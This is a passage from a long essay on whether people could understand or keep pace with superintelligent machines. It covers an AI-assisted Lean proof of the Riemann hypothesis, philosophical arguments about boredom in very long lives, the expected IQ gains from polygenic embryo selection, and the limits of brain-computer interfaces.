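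Mathematicians had to think seriously about this question in 2026. The Understanding AI article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than twenty of them at a congress that July. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at professional mathematicians' work very soon. Yu Deng, another new medallist, thought AI would help mathematicians without replacing them, and that "the joy we get from studying math will not change". Several argued that solving open problems was only one purpose of mathematics.

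Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), he released about 17 million lines of code and no readable paper. The code was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proved the hypothesis. Mathematicians then had very good reason to believe the result, but almost no idea why it was true.

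Interviewers had spent about a year and a half asking mathematicians how they would feel about this. *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* (HeadTopics, 2026), a Japanese summary of the recordings, gives their answers, all from before Alpöge's announcement. Jordan Ellenberg said he would not count a vast proof nobody could read as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich said he did mathematics to understand, so he would ask the machine how it had done it. Adam Brown hoped that machines would surpass people at explaining proofs as well as finding them.

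Daniel Litt distinguished between proofs that people don't understand because nobody has explained them well and proofs that are too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime. He expected many mathematicians to set to work on a proof of the first kind, with AI's help. He thought a proof of the second kind would make them more confident of something they already believed but would not change their lives much.

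When the real proof arrived, some mathematicians were unhappy. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł's complaint to *Quanta* that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which the proof did not answer at all. But people began making it readable almost at once:

- By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein had a 265-page working guide, which he had written with several AI systems. As Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove.
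- On 25 November, a team at Anthropic cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, other people wrote explanations of 1,155 and 1,687 pages with a lot of help from AI, but no one had yet completed a full independent human review.
- On 2 December, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, offered a short derivation with one necessary bound still missing.

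So at least some of the difficulty was of Litt's first kind. The machine's proof was badly presented, and people began improving it with machines' help within days. This is encouraging, but the readers were specialists and the proof drew heavily on existing number theory. The number theorist Ana Caraiani called it largely a victory for human mathematics because of that reliance on existing work, according to Mosregtoday's *Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ*, which relays a *Financial Times* report. Moravec, by contrast, was thinking of machines that would build on their own ideas for ages.

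The same report shows how a mathematician can still contribute while relying partly on work he does not understand. Another number theorist, whose name the Russian text gives as Dongryul Kim, had found that an OpenAI proof about one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, simplified his own work. Nobody had verified the proof, he did not understand it himself, and he did not know whether anyone else did.

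Mathematicians have offered several reassurances. Early in 2026, a high school student asked Martin Hairer, also a Fields medallist, whether mathematics would lose some of its magic if a machine could solve problems much better than people. Hairer answered that mathematics was quite "safe", because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea (*These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, The Indian Express, 2026). Within the year, that answer looked much less convincing. Campante, in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, argues that knowledge is of little use until people understand it, so experts who can interpret the machines' work may become more valuable. That could hold for some time, but it will stop being true if Brown is right that machines will also be better than people at explaining.

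Deng's joy and Kontorovich's curiosity don't depend on machines having any weakness. A person who finally sees why a theorem is true has gained something, even if a machine found the proof, wrote the explanation and answered every question. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that in an October lecture Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, called problem-solving only a means to broader ends. If understanding is one of those ends, people can keep pursuing it when they are no longer needed to solve problems.

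Young mathematicians have more immediate reasons to worry. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a professor in Bengaluru, told the same newspaper that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt. Losing a career can ruin years of someone's life, but it is weak evidence that a long life would lose its point for Moravec's explorer, who has eons to live and doesn't need to earn a living.

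Living for eons would also change what counts as too long to read. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) puts the unpublished written version of Alpöge's proof at 60,000 pages. Alpöge had earlier given a figure of 250,000, which he later admitted was a joke. Reading 60,000 pages at twenty pages a day would take a little over eight years. Few people with a normal lifespan would spend that long on one proof, but someone who expected to live for a million years might.

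More time will not help someone understand an idea that doesn't fit in a human head, just as Vinge's dog might gain nothing from a thousand years of thinking. Moravec's premise is most convincing if the machines' best discoveries are like that, but nobody knows how many would be. Even if they are, the explorer would first have an enormous amount of new material that he could understand. Whether that would be enough depends on how much he minds missing the rest.

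### Would so long a life have kept its point anyway?

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that living forever would become intolerable even without superintelligent machines. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its name from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has taken an elixir of life and been 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose and dies.

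Williams thought that people are kept going by "categorical" desires, which give them a reason to be alive at all. Someone may want to live to finish a book or see a child grow up. By contrast, wanting to be free of toothache is only a wish about what life should be like while it lasts. He argued that if Elina's character stays the same, everything that could happen to her and mean something to her will eventually have happened, and her categorical desires will run out. If her character keeps changing, it becomes unclear why she should now care about the life of whoever she turns into.

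Moravec proposed editing out the boredom. Williams would not have accepted this, because he thought a bored person could be accurately perceiving that their surroundings had little left to offer. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom similarly distinguishes feeling bored from doing something that is in fact boring. Technology could abolish the feeling, and a person might then spend a million years fascinated by something trivial.

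In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), the philosopher John Martin Fischer pointed out a weakness in Williams's argument. Some pleasures wear out after once or twice, but others, such as music, good food and the company of friends, can stay good if people space them out. Elina's boredom may also be due more to her own character than to the length of her life. And Williams was writing about living forever, whereas Moravec's explorer might be satisfied with a few eons.

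A wish to understand the universe ought to last longer than most desires, because each answer tends to raise new questions. Williams doubted that even intellectual inquiry could fill an eternity. But if the danger is running out of new things that matter to a person, the superintelligent machines that Moravec expected to spoil a long life could help, since they would keep finding more. This would require the person to understand enough of what they found and not to mind that the machines found it first.

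## Could biological enhancement make people smart enough?

If people can't understand some of the machines' ideas, one remedy is to use biology to make people smarter. Moravec dismissed genetically improved people as second-rate robots, but companies already sell a service that they say will give parents cleverer children. "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too," wrote Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus Genomics, when he launched the company's newest genetic models in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), Nucleus claims a gap of about 14 IQ points between the best and worst of ten embryos. IQ scores average 100, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 15, so a gain of 14 points would lift an average child above roughly four people in five, but parents can expect at most about half that gain.

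### Choosing an embryo

Nucleus doesn't alter anyone's DNA. It helps parents choose among embryos that they have already made through in vitro fertilisation (IVF):

1. Doctors collect eggs and fertilise them outside the body, which usually produces several embryos.
2. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA.
3. A program gives each embryo a polygenic score, which is a sum of many small genetic effects.
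4. Doctors implant the embryo with the highest score.

The score has a simple form:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ

Here x₁ is the number of copies of the first genetic variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), b₁ is the estimated effect of one copy on IQ, and so on for all m variants. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of many adults, about 500,000 in Nucleus's case.

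The average gain, compared with implanting one of n embryos at random, is

expected gain = i(n) × r × s

The first term, i(n), is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for ten draws and only 2.51 for a hundred. The last term, s, is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings, who differ less than strangers do. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, s is 15 × √0.5, or about 10.6 points.

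The middle term, r, is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains why a correlation among strangers can't be used instead. Some early scores partly reflected genes that are common in well-off families, whose children do better for social reasons. Such a score can predict which of two strangers has the higher IQ, but it is of little use for comparing two embryos with the same parents. Researchers therefore check whether the sibling with the higher score also tends to have the higher IQ.

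In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) took r × s to be 7.5 points, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). A blog post on their paper, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), calls this the difference between a clerical and a professional job. But r × s is 7.5 points only if r is about 0.71, meaning the score accounts for half of the variation in IQ among siblings. Nucleus claims 19 per cent for its new score, which makes r about 0.44 and r × s about 4.6 points.

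| Embryos | i(n) | Gain if r × s = 7.5 (Shulman and Bostrom) | Gain if r × s = 4.6 (Nucleus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.6 |

The advertised 14 points is the difference between the lowest- and highest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. Without the test, parents would on average get an average embryo, so that is the right comparison, and Nucleus's own whitepaper puts the gain over it at about 7 points. A typical IVF cycle yields only about five viable embryos, which reduces the gain to about 5 points. Some embryos also fail to implant, and the parents then have to use a lower-scoring one.

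Making more embryos soon helps very little. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by an enthusiast for genetic enhancement, estimates that going from 100 embryos to 200 would add one IQ point.

### Is the figure of seven points credible?

Earlier estimates were lower. Freedom Bunker cites a 2019 calculation of a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from choosing among five embryos and 3 from ten. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, simulated 100,000 families and got about 3.5 points from ten embryos with the scores then available. It also estimated that the maximum gain from any score of this kind was about 6 points, because a large study of siblings had found that common variants account for only 14 per cent of the variation in IQ within families.

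Nucleus's 19 per cent is above that limit, but the two figures measure different things. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, who had taken a short reasoning test, and it adjusted for the effect of luck on their results. The adjustment is fair in principle, because parents want an able child rather than a high mark on one test, but it relies on an estimate of how noisy the test is. The Infinitesimal's 14 per cent includes no such adjustment and would be higher with one.

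Nucleus also says its score captures about 62 per cent of the common genetic variance in ability. If so, even a perfect score of this type would raise the gain from ten embryos only to about 9 points. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* reaches the same upper bound by a different method. A gain of 7 points from ten embryos is therefore possible, but that figure is a company's claim about its own product and is already close to the limit.

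An average gain also leaves a lot to chance. By Nucleus's own figures, the top-scoring embryo of ten would turn out less intelligent than another chosen at random from the same batch about 30% of the time. A week before the launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its existing service could accurately identify which embryo would be smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

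A gain of seven IQ points would matter more to a whole population than to one family. If every child in a generation gained that much, about four times as many of them would score above 145. But nearly everyone would have to conceive through IVF. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* described the likely effects over fifty years as significant but "likely not drastic".

### The companies and their critics

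Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* names four companies that sell polygenic selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Orchid and Genomic Prediction emphasise disease, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*, while Herasight also scores embryos for height, longevity and IQ, as Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes a Nucleus service that covers about 2,000 hereditary diseases, along with eye colour and intelligence. City News Service reports that a full cycle usually costs $50,000 to $200,000, and that in 2025 there were hundreds of children worldwide born from embryos selected this way, the oldest just over five.

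The genetics researcher Porneso (2026) notes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional bodies have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists disagree about them. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main US body for fertility doctors, concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening on patients.

One of critics' main concerns is that genetic scores work less well for people whose ancestors are poorly represented in the data. Nucleus tested its intelligence score on siblings of European descent, so a family from Nigeria or Japan should expect less than 7 points, though nobody can say exactly how much less.

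Side effects are the other worry, because many variants affect several traits. The Infinitesimal cites genetic correlations of 0.21 between IQ and autism and −0.25 between IQ and conscientiousness. It also calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for years of education, a trait related to IQ, could raise the risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4. A footnote adds that the correlations could be weaker within families than in the population, in which case selection would have smaller side effects.

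Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* agrees with part of the criticism. It says that customers can't judge a score unless the company tests it within families and publishes its methods, and that Herasight has done this for 17 diseases. This is a good answer on accuracy for those diseases, but it doesn't show what else changes when parents select for intelligence, and the children are still too young for anyone to check.

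Laws on embryo selection differ between countries. British clinics may test embryos only for medical conditions that the regulator has approved, which rules out selection for IQ. In the United States, no federal law limits the traits that parents may choose.

### Stronger methods

Choosing among embryos can only find the best combination of genes that the two parents have. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for research on human intelligence, sets a much higher goal of many people seven standard deviations above the mean. He thinks nobody alive is clever enough to make advanced AI safe. About one person in a trillion would naturally be that far above the mean, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so there has probably never been a person that intelligent.

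Iterated embryo selection would repeat embryo selection many times without waiting for children to grow up. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. Shulman and Bostrom imagined that each round might take six months or less. In theory, ten rounds at 7 IQ points each would add 70 points in about five years.

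The real total would probably be lower, because each round of selection leaves less genetic variation to select from, and the score becomes less accurate as generations reshuffle the DNA. Any side effects would also build up with each round. The final child would be less closely related to the couple who raised it than an ordinary child would be, because the process needs many donors to avoid inbreeding.

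The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from human stem cells, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the method. Researchers have bred mice from lab-grown eggs. Conception, a start-up backed by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, is trying to turn human blood cells into eggs, but City News Service describes this research as still at an early stage.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the hardest part is epigenetic. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that control which genes an embryo switches on, and a cell with excellent DNA but the wrong marks may not grow into a healthy baby. Nobody fully understands which marks are needed or how to restore them. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* suggests scientists might largely avoid the problem by selecting whole chromosomes from many donors, but they would first have to learn to transplant a chromosome intact.

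Another approach is to edit many variants in a single embryo. *Embryo Editing*, also on Branwen's website, points out that doctors could edit just the embryo they were about to implant, and that a failed implantation would be a much smaller loss for the parents than it is with selection. But editing requires more knowledge. A polygenic score can use a variant that has no effect itself but sits next to one that does, because people usually inherit the two together. An editor has to find and change the variants that have an effect, perhaps hundreds of them in the same embryo, without damaging anything else.

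The only known babies from edited embryos were born in China in 2018 and 2019, after the scientist He Jiankui tried to change a single gene. He went to prison for it. Many countries ban the practice, and since 2015 the US Congress has used a clause in its annual spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering any trial of it. Start-ups have still entered the field. By late 2025, Preventive had raised $30 million, partly from Altman, and Manhattan Genomics was recruiting scientists. Both companies said they wanted to prevent disease, not raise intelligence.

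Benson-Tilsen's estimate for changes to the genome before birth starts from a method that could raise an embryo's genetic score for IQ by ten standard deviations. Existing scores explain more than a ninth of the variation in IQ, so he estimates that at least a third of this increase would carry over to intelligence, a gain of about 50 points. That is less than half of his goal, unless the parents are already exceptional. The estimate assumes that effects measured in ordinary people keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed. They may well do so for some distance, but nobody has data on where they would stop.

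Adults who want the gain themselves would need edits to their existing brain cells. Benson-Tilsen gives an "optimistic ceiling" of two or three standard deviations for this approach, or 30 to 45 IQ points, which would be an extraordinary gain for one person. But the gene-editing tool would have to reach billions of cells, it damages some DNA in the process, and many of the relevant genes had their effect in childhood.

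### Drugs and brain stimulation

Drugs are the one kind of enhancement that healthy adults can try immediately, but they do very little. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance on mental tests by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and modafinil, which keeps people awake, by about a tenth. They found no clear benefit from amphetamine. A fifth of a standard deviation would be 3 points on an IQ scale, and the gain lasts only as long as the dose. The evidence for electrical stimulation through the scalp is no better. Horvath and colleagues reviewed single sessions of one common type in 2015 and found no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking.

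Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs as "weaksauce", and his overview gives a general reason to expect them to be weak, which he calls Algernon's law. If a simple change to the brain made people more intelligent without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. The argument is weaker for changes that evolution could not make, such as putting wires in the brain, and for those that use more energy, since food is now easier to get. Embryo selection also avoids it to some extent, because parents may want intelligence even where evolution would have favoured something else. These exceptions do not apply to a pill that slightly changes the brain's existing chemistry.

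### Twenty years of growing up

The credible gain from embryo selection today is about 3 to 7 IQ points for parents with ten good embryos, and less for most parents. Gains of 50 points or more are conceivable, but they depend on making eggs from stem cells or editing embryos on a scale that nobody has shown to be safe.

Genetically enhanced children would have to grow up before they could do research. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* estimates that an enhanced baby would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. If parents used Nucleus's new model within a month of its release, their child would be born in mid-2027 and start contributing to research between about 2047 and 2052. Better genes might shorten that time a little, but even prodigies need many years of childhood and study.

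Selection might eventually produce a researcher 50 IQ points above today's best mathematicians, who could perhaps understand much of what machines explained and so partly satisfy Moravec's explorer. But IQ only ranks people against other people, and a higher rank doesn't make neurons fire faster. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while light in an optical cable travels about two million times as fast. Selection can improve the arrangement of living tissue, but it can't make that tissue carry signals as fast as cable. Nobody can copy the researcher, either. A country that wants a thousand more enhanced mathematicians has to raise a thousand more children, whereas an AI company can start a thousand more copies of its best model the same day.

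## Could a brain-computer interface join a person to a machine intelligence?

A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a faster machine but doesn't make the brain itself any faster. A crude version already exists. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a man who had lost the ability to speak and now uses a Neuralink implant to give orders to Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. He also used it to phone his wife in a synthetic voice. Neuralink has tried these features with only one person and has published no figures for their speed or accuracy.

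The implant is a great help to this man. But it sends Grok ordinary language, and anyone who can talk could give the same orders through a microphone. People who hope to merge with AI want a closer connection than that.

### How an interface works

Most interfaces that restore communication do not read thoughts. They detect a person's attempts to move. *Nature Neuroscience* published a good example in March 2026, a typing system for people with paralysis. Going by the paper, *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), and the account in Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*, it works like this:

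1. Surgeons place tiny electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement.
2. A screen shows an ordinary keyboard, with each letter matched to a finger and a position (up, down or curled). The user tries to make the movement, though the hand stays still.
3. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons, and a program works out which letter the user was aiming for. It needs as few as 30 practice sentences to learn this.
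4. A simple language model corrects unlikely sequences, and the text appears.

Speech interfaces do much the same with attempted movements of the lips, tongue and voice box.

Electrodes inside the brain give the clearest signal, but they require open surgery and can shift or stop working. The company Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its electrodes through a blood vessel, and Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on the brain's surface. Ultrasound could cover much larger areas without piercing the brain, but it usually detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity by a second or more.

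Writing to the brain is far behind reading from it. A device can make neurons fire by passing a current through a nearby electrode, but engineers rarely know what pattern of firing would mean something to the person. The main success is the cochlear implant, which stimulates the nerve from the ear and has given some hearing to more than a million people. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues stimulated a paralysed man's brain to give him a sense of touch in a robotic arm, which roughly halved the time he needed to pick up and move objects.

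Vision has been harder. Zheng and Meister (2024) wrote in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that after decades of work on electrical retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind. In a trial published in 2025, however, a retinal chip called PRIMA let most of its patients read letters again. Neuralink's implant for the blind, Blindsight, would stimulate the visual part of the brain directly. According to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, no person has received one, and the company has published results only from monkeys.

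A memory experiment came closer to what merging would need. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. They estimated the firing pattern that went with successful memorising in each patient and played it back while the patient studied pictures. Scores on the memory test rose by about a third. The patients still had to look at the pictures, though, and nobody has yet put a new fact, or even a sentence, into a brain except through the senses.

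### What Musk, Kurzweil and Altman hope for

Elon Musk thinks people are already partly merged with their phones and computers, but that the connection is too slow. People can take in a screen at a glance, but they have to reply with their thumbs. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in remarks that Zheng and Meister quote. "It's just too slow." In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he suggested that an AI communicating at a trillion bits per second would find talking to us like talking to a tree. He sees the implant partly as a safety measure, because he hopes a faster link would make it easier for AI to follow what people collectively want.

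The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wants to enlarge the brain. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he describes the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as a hierarchy in which each level recognises more abstract patterns than the one below. Our ancestors evolved more neocortex and gained language, art and science. Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect the top levels of the neocortex to artificial ones in the cloud, and that by 2045 this will have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold. Since 2005 he has given 2045 as the date of the singularity. *Fortune* reported on 3 September 2026 that he advises Subsense, a start-up that hopes to use nanoparticles instead of surgery.

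In "The Merge", a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman argued that humans and AI should become one team, because two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Without one, he wrote, humans might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. He thought the merge could take the form of electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot.

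Altman's argument requires more than a fast connection, because rivals who can communicate quickly are still rivals. An implant would make a person and a machine into one team only if it gave them the same aims or gave the person some control over the machine. It would also do nothing for people without implants, or about machines connected to nobody.

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, and OpenAI, which he runs, has invested in it. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that Altman is a co-founder "in a personal capacity" and that the new devices will "interface with the brain at much higher bandwidth". It doesn't say how much higher, or how much OpenAI invested. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites reports of a first funding round of about $250 million. Merge Labs intends to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes.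 Two of its other founders, Mikhail Shapiro and Sumner Norman, helped show that ultrasound can reveal which movement a monkey is about to make. OpenAI's post describes Merge Labs as a research lab with a long-term mission and reports no results.

### What the trials have achieved

Neuralink has the most ambitious stated aims and one of the largest trials. The trial had 21 participants by 28 January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own announcements. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* relays a social media post from June about a 26th participant, but it is unclear whether Neuralink has confirmed this. In July 2024, Musk predicted about a thousand participants by 2026.

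Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, while the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, some of the threads pulled out of the brain within weeks. The company disclosed this in a single paragraph of a blog post in May 2024, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient's brain implant is partially 'retracted'*. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that about 80 to 85 per cent of Arbaugh's electrodes stopped giving signals, and that Musk estimated only about 400 were working in the second patient. Neuralink rewrote its software so that Arbaugh could control his cursor again. It says that after further fixes the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that the device has caused no serious harm.

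The participants' achievements are still impressive. Arbaugh has gone back to studying, another participant uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, and a third has fed himself with a robotic arm. Some have typed at up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink is aiming for 140 words per minute, the speed of conversation, in its speech trial.

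Neuralink also says that some participants control a cursor as well as a healthy person with a mouse, at 8 to 10 bits per second. In tests of this kind, a square lights up on a grid and the participant clicks on it. The usual formula is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (right clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

where N is the number of squares. With 900 squares, each right click earns about 9.8 bits, so 10 bits per second means roughly one correct click per second. The computer chooses the square, so the score shows how precisely someone can point and says little about how quickly they can express a thought. It also depends on the test. In another pointing task, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, ordinary mouse users managed only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second. Those using Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, managed less than 0.5.

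University researchers have published the most reliable results on text. The typing system reached 22 words per minute, and Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that 1.6 per cent of words were wrong. In 2023, teams at Stanford and in San Francisco decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words per minute, but got roughly one word in four wrong. A year later, a team at the University of California, Davis, reached around 32 words per minute with about 3 per cent wrong.

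Paradromics, one of Neuralink's main rivals, advertises a much higher figure, saying its Connexus implant achieved more than 200 bits per second in benchmark tests. This figure measures the information the device collected, and the company does not present it as the speed at which any patient communicated.

Regulators still treat nearly all of these devices as experimental. No health authority has approved a Neuralink product, although the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Precision's film in 2025 for use of up to 30 days. *A Paralyzed Man Just Typed 22 Words Per Minute With His Brain* (Blackwell, 2026), an article on a technology website, reports that China has approved the first commercial implant that goes inside the skull.

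All these trials are medical. Neuralink's first study is an early feasibility study, and Contrary Research, which writes for investors, says Neuralink plans to explore implants for enhancement once it has shown that the technology is safe. An implant that lets someone who cannot speak communicate at 40 words per minute can change their life, but it would give a healthy person a slower way to type than they already have.

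### Would a faster connection help?

Engineers will surely improve on 40 words per minute. The harder question is how much faster a person could go if the connection were perfect. Zheng and Meister, who work at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. Their simplest example is an expert typist who copies out a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or two words per second:

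2 words × 5 letters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

They count only one bit per letter because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Meister explained the figure another way in an interview with The Transmitter, saying that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of them takes about 10 bits. Over an hour this comes to 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. Someone would have to type non-stop for about four weeks to match the data in one three-megabyte photograph.

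The same count gives a rough idea of where the implants stand:

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by attempted finger movements (2026) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing by imagined finger movements (Neuralink's figure) | up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech, San Francisco (2023) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Reading aloud at a comfortable speed | 160 | 13 |

Musk could say these figures prove his point, since they all depend on muscles or on attempts to use them. So Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. One record-holder at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds beforehand. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits per second, while hardly needing his hands. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds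 took in about 18 bits per second. If fingers were the main limit, people should be much faster at these tasks, which barely use them.

Zheng and Meister conclude that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he might as well use a telephone. They use the term "Musk illusion" for the feeling that much more is going on inside one's head. A person could have any one of a thousand thoughts in the next second, and this feels like having all of them at once.

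The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Their own table lists rates from about 5 to 50 bits per second, with reading at 28 to 45. The figure also depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) notes that speech carries about 39 bits per second counted by its sounds but only about 13 counted by its words. Even 50 bits per second would fit easily down a telephone line, so the higher estimates still don't support the idea of a high-speed link.

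The investment firm Social Capital cites the same 10 bits as a reason to build brain implants, and compares a person to someone with fibre-optic internet who can reply only through a 1990s modem. This argument assumes that the connection is the slow part, but Zheng and Meister's evidence suggests that the person is.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). He and Andrew Pruszynski later made this objection in a published comment, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises. They may well be right about walking, in which case a fast link could help someone control a robot body gracefully. But they accept that the limit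 applies to deliberate thinking, which includes telling an AI what one wants or following its explanation.

Matt Angle, the founder of Paradromics, has a commercial interest in the answer but makes two good points. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera, which has to take a detailed photograph to read a few characters on a number plate. Similarly, a device may need thousands of electrodes to extract 10 useful bits per second reliably. He also argues that people care about more than getting tasks done. He imagines a player who throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each throw conveys one bit, and a robot could do the throwing, but the player would miss the fun. This is an excellent reason to give paralysed people rich, detailed interfaces,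 but not a reason to expect anyone to think faster.

The reply that helps Musk most is that all the estimates come from people using natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. The biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang makes this point in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), but doubts that tapping such a stream would help much. People prepare words they never say and movements they cancel. An implant that picked up more of these would give its owner more to check, because the owner would have to decide which ones they meant. Predictive software could save some effort, as it does on a phone, but people would still have to form their intentions and approve the result.

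Most healthy people can already give a computer instructions faster, and easily, by dictating instead of typing. Someone who types at 40 words per minute and dictates at 160 becomes four times faster. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on working with AI agents, puts the limit for spoken instructions at about 20 bits per second. It finds more room for improvement in communication from agent to user, since an agent can show a diagram instead of a page of prose.

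Moravec's explorer would not struggle to give instructions. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" has 28 characters, so typing it at 10 bits per second takes about three seconds. When Claude found a proof, getting anyone to understand it took the most time.

### Why not use the eyes?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made a more general objection, that sending more data to the brain would not help unless the brain also got better at interpreting it. People already take in data quickly. By his figure, the retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. Since almost the whole brain is involved in turning data into understanding, an engineer trying to improve that process would end up building an artificial brain. Bostrom argued that surgery would then be unnecessary, because the computer could work just as well outside the skull.

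He also doubted that people could download ideas from one another, or from a machine, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. Xie and Alanwar cite some evidence for this, a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. People can still communicate in words because they share the words and each listener supplies the meaning. An implant that bypassed words would have to translate directly between brains.

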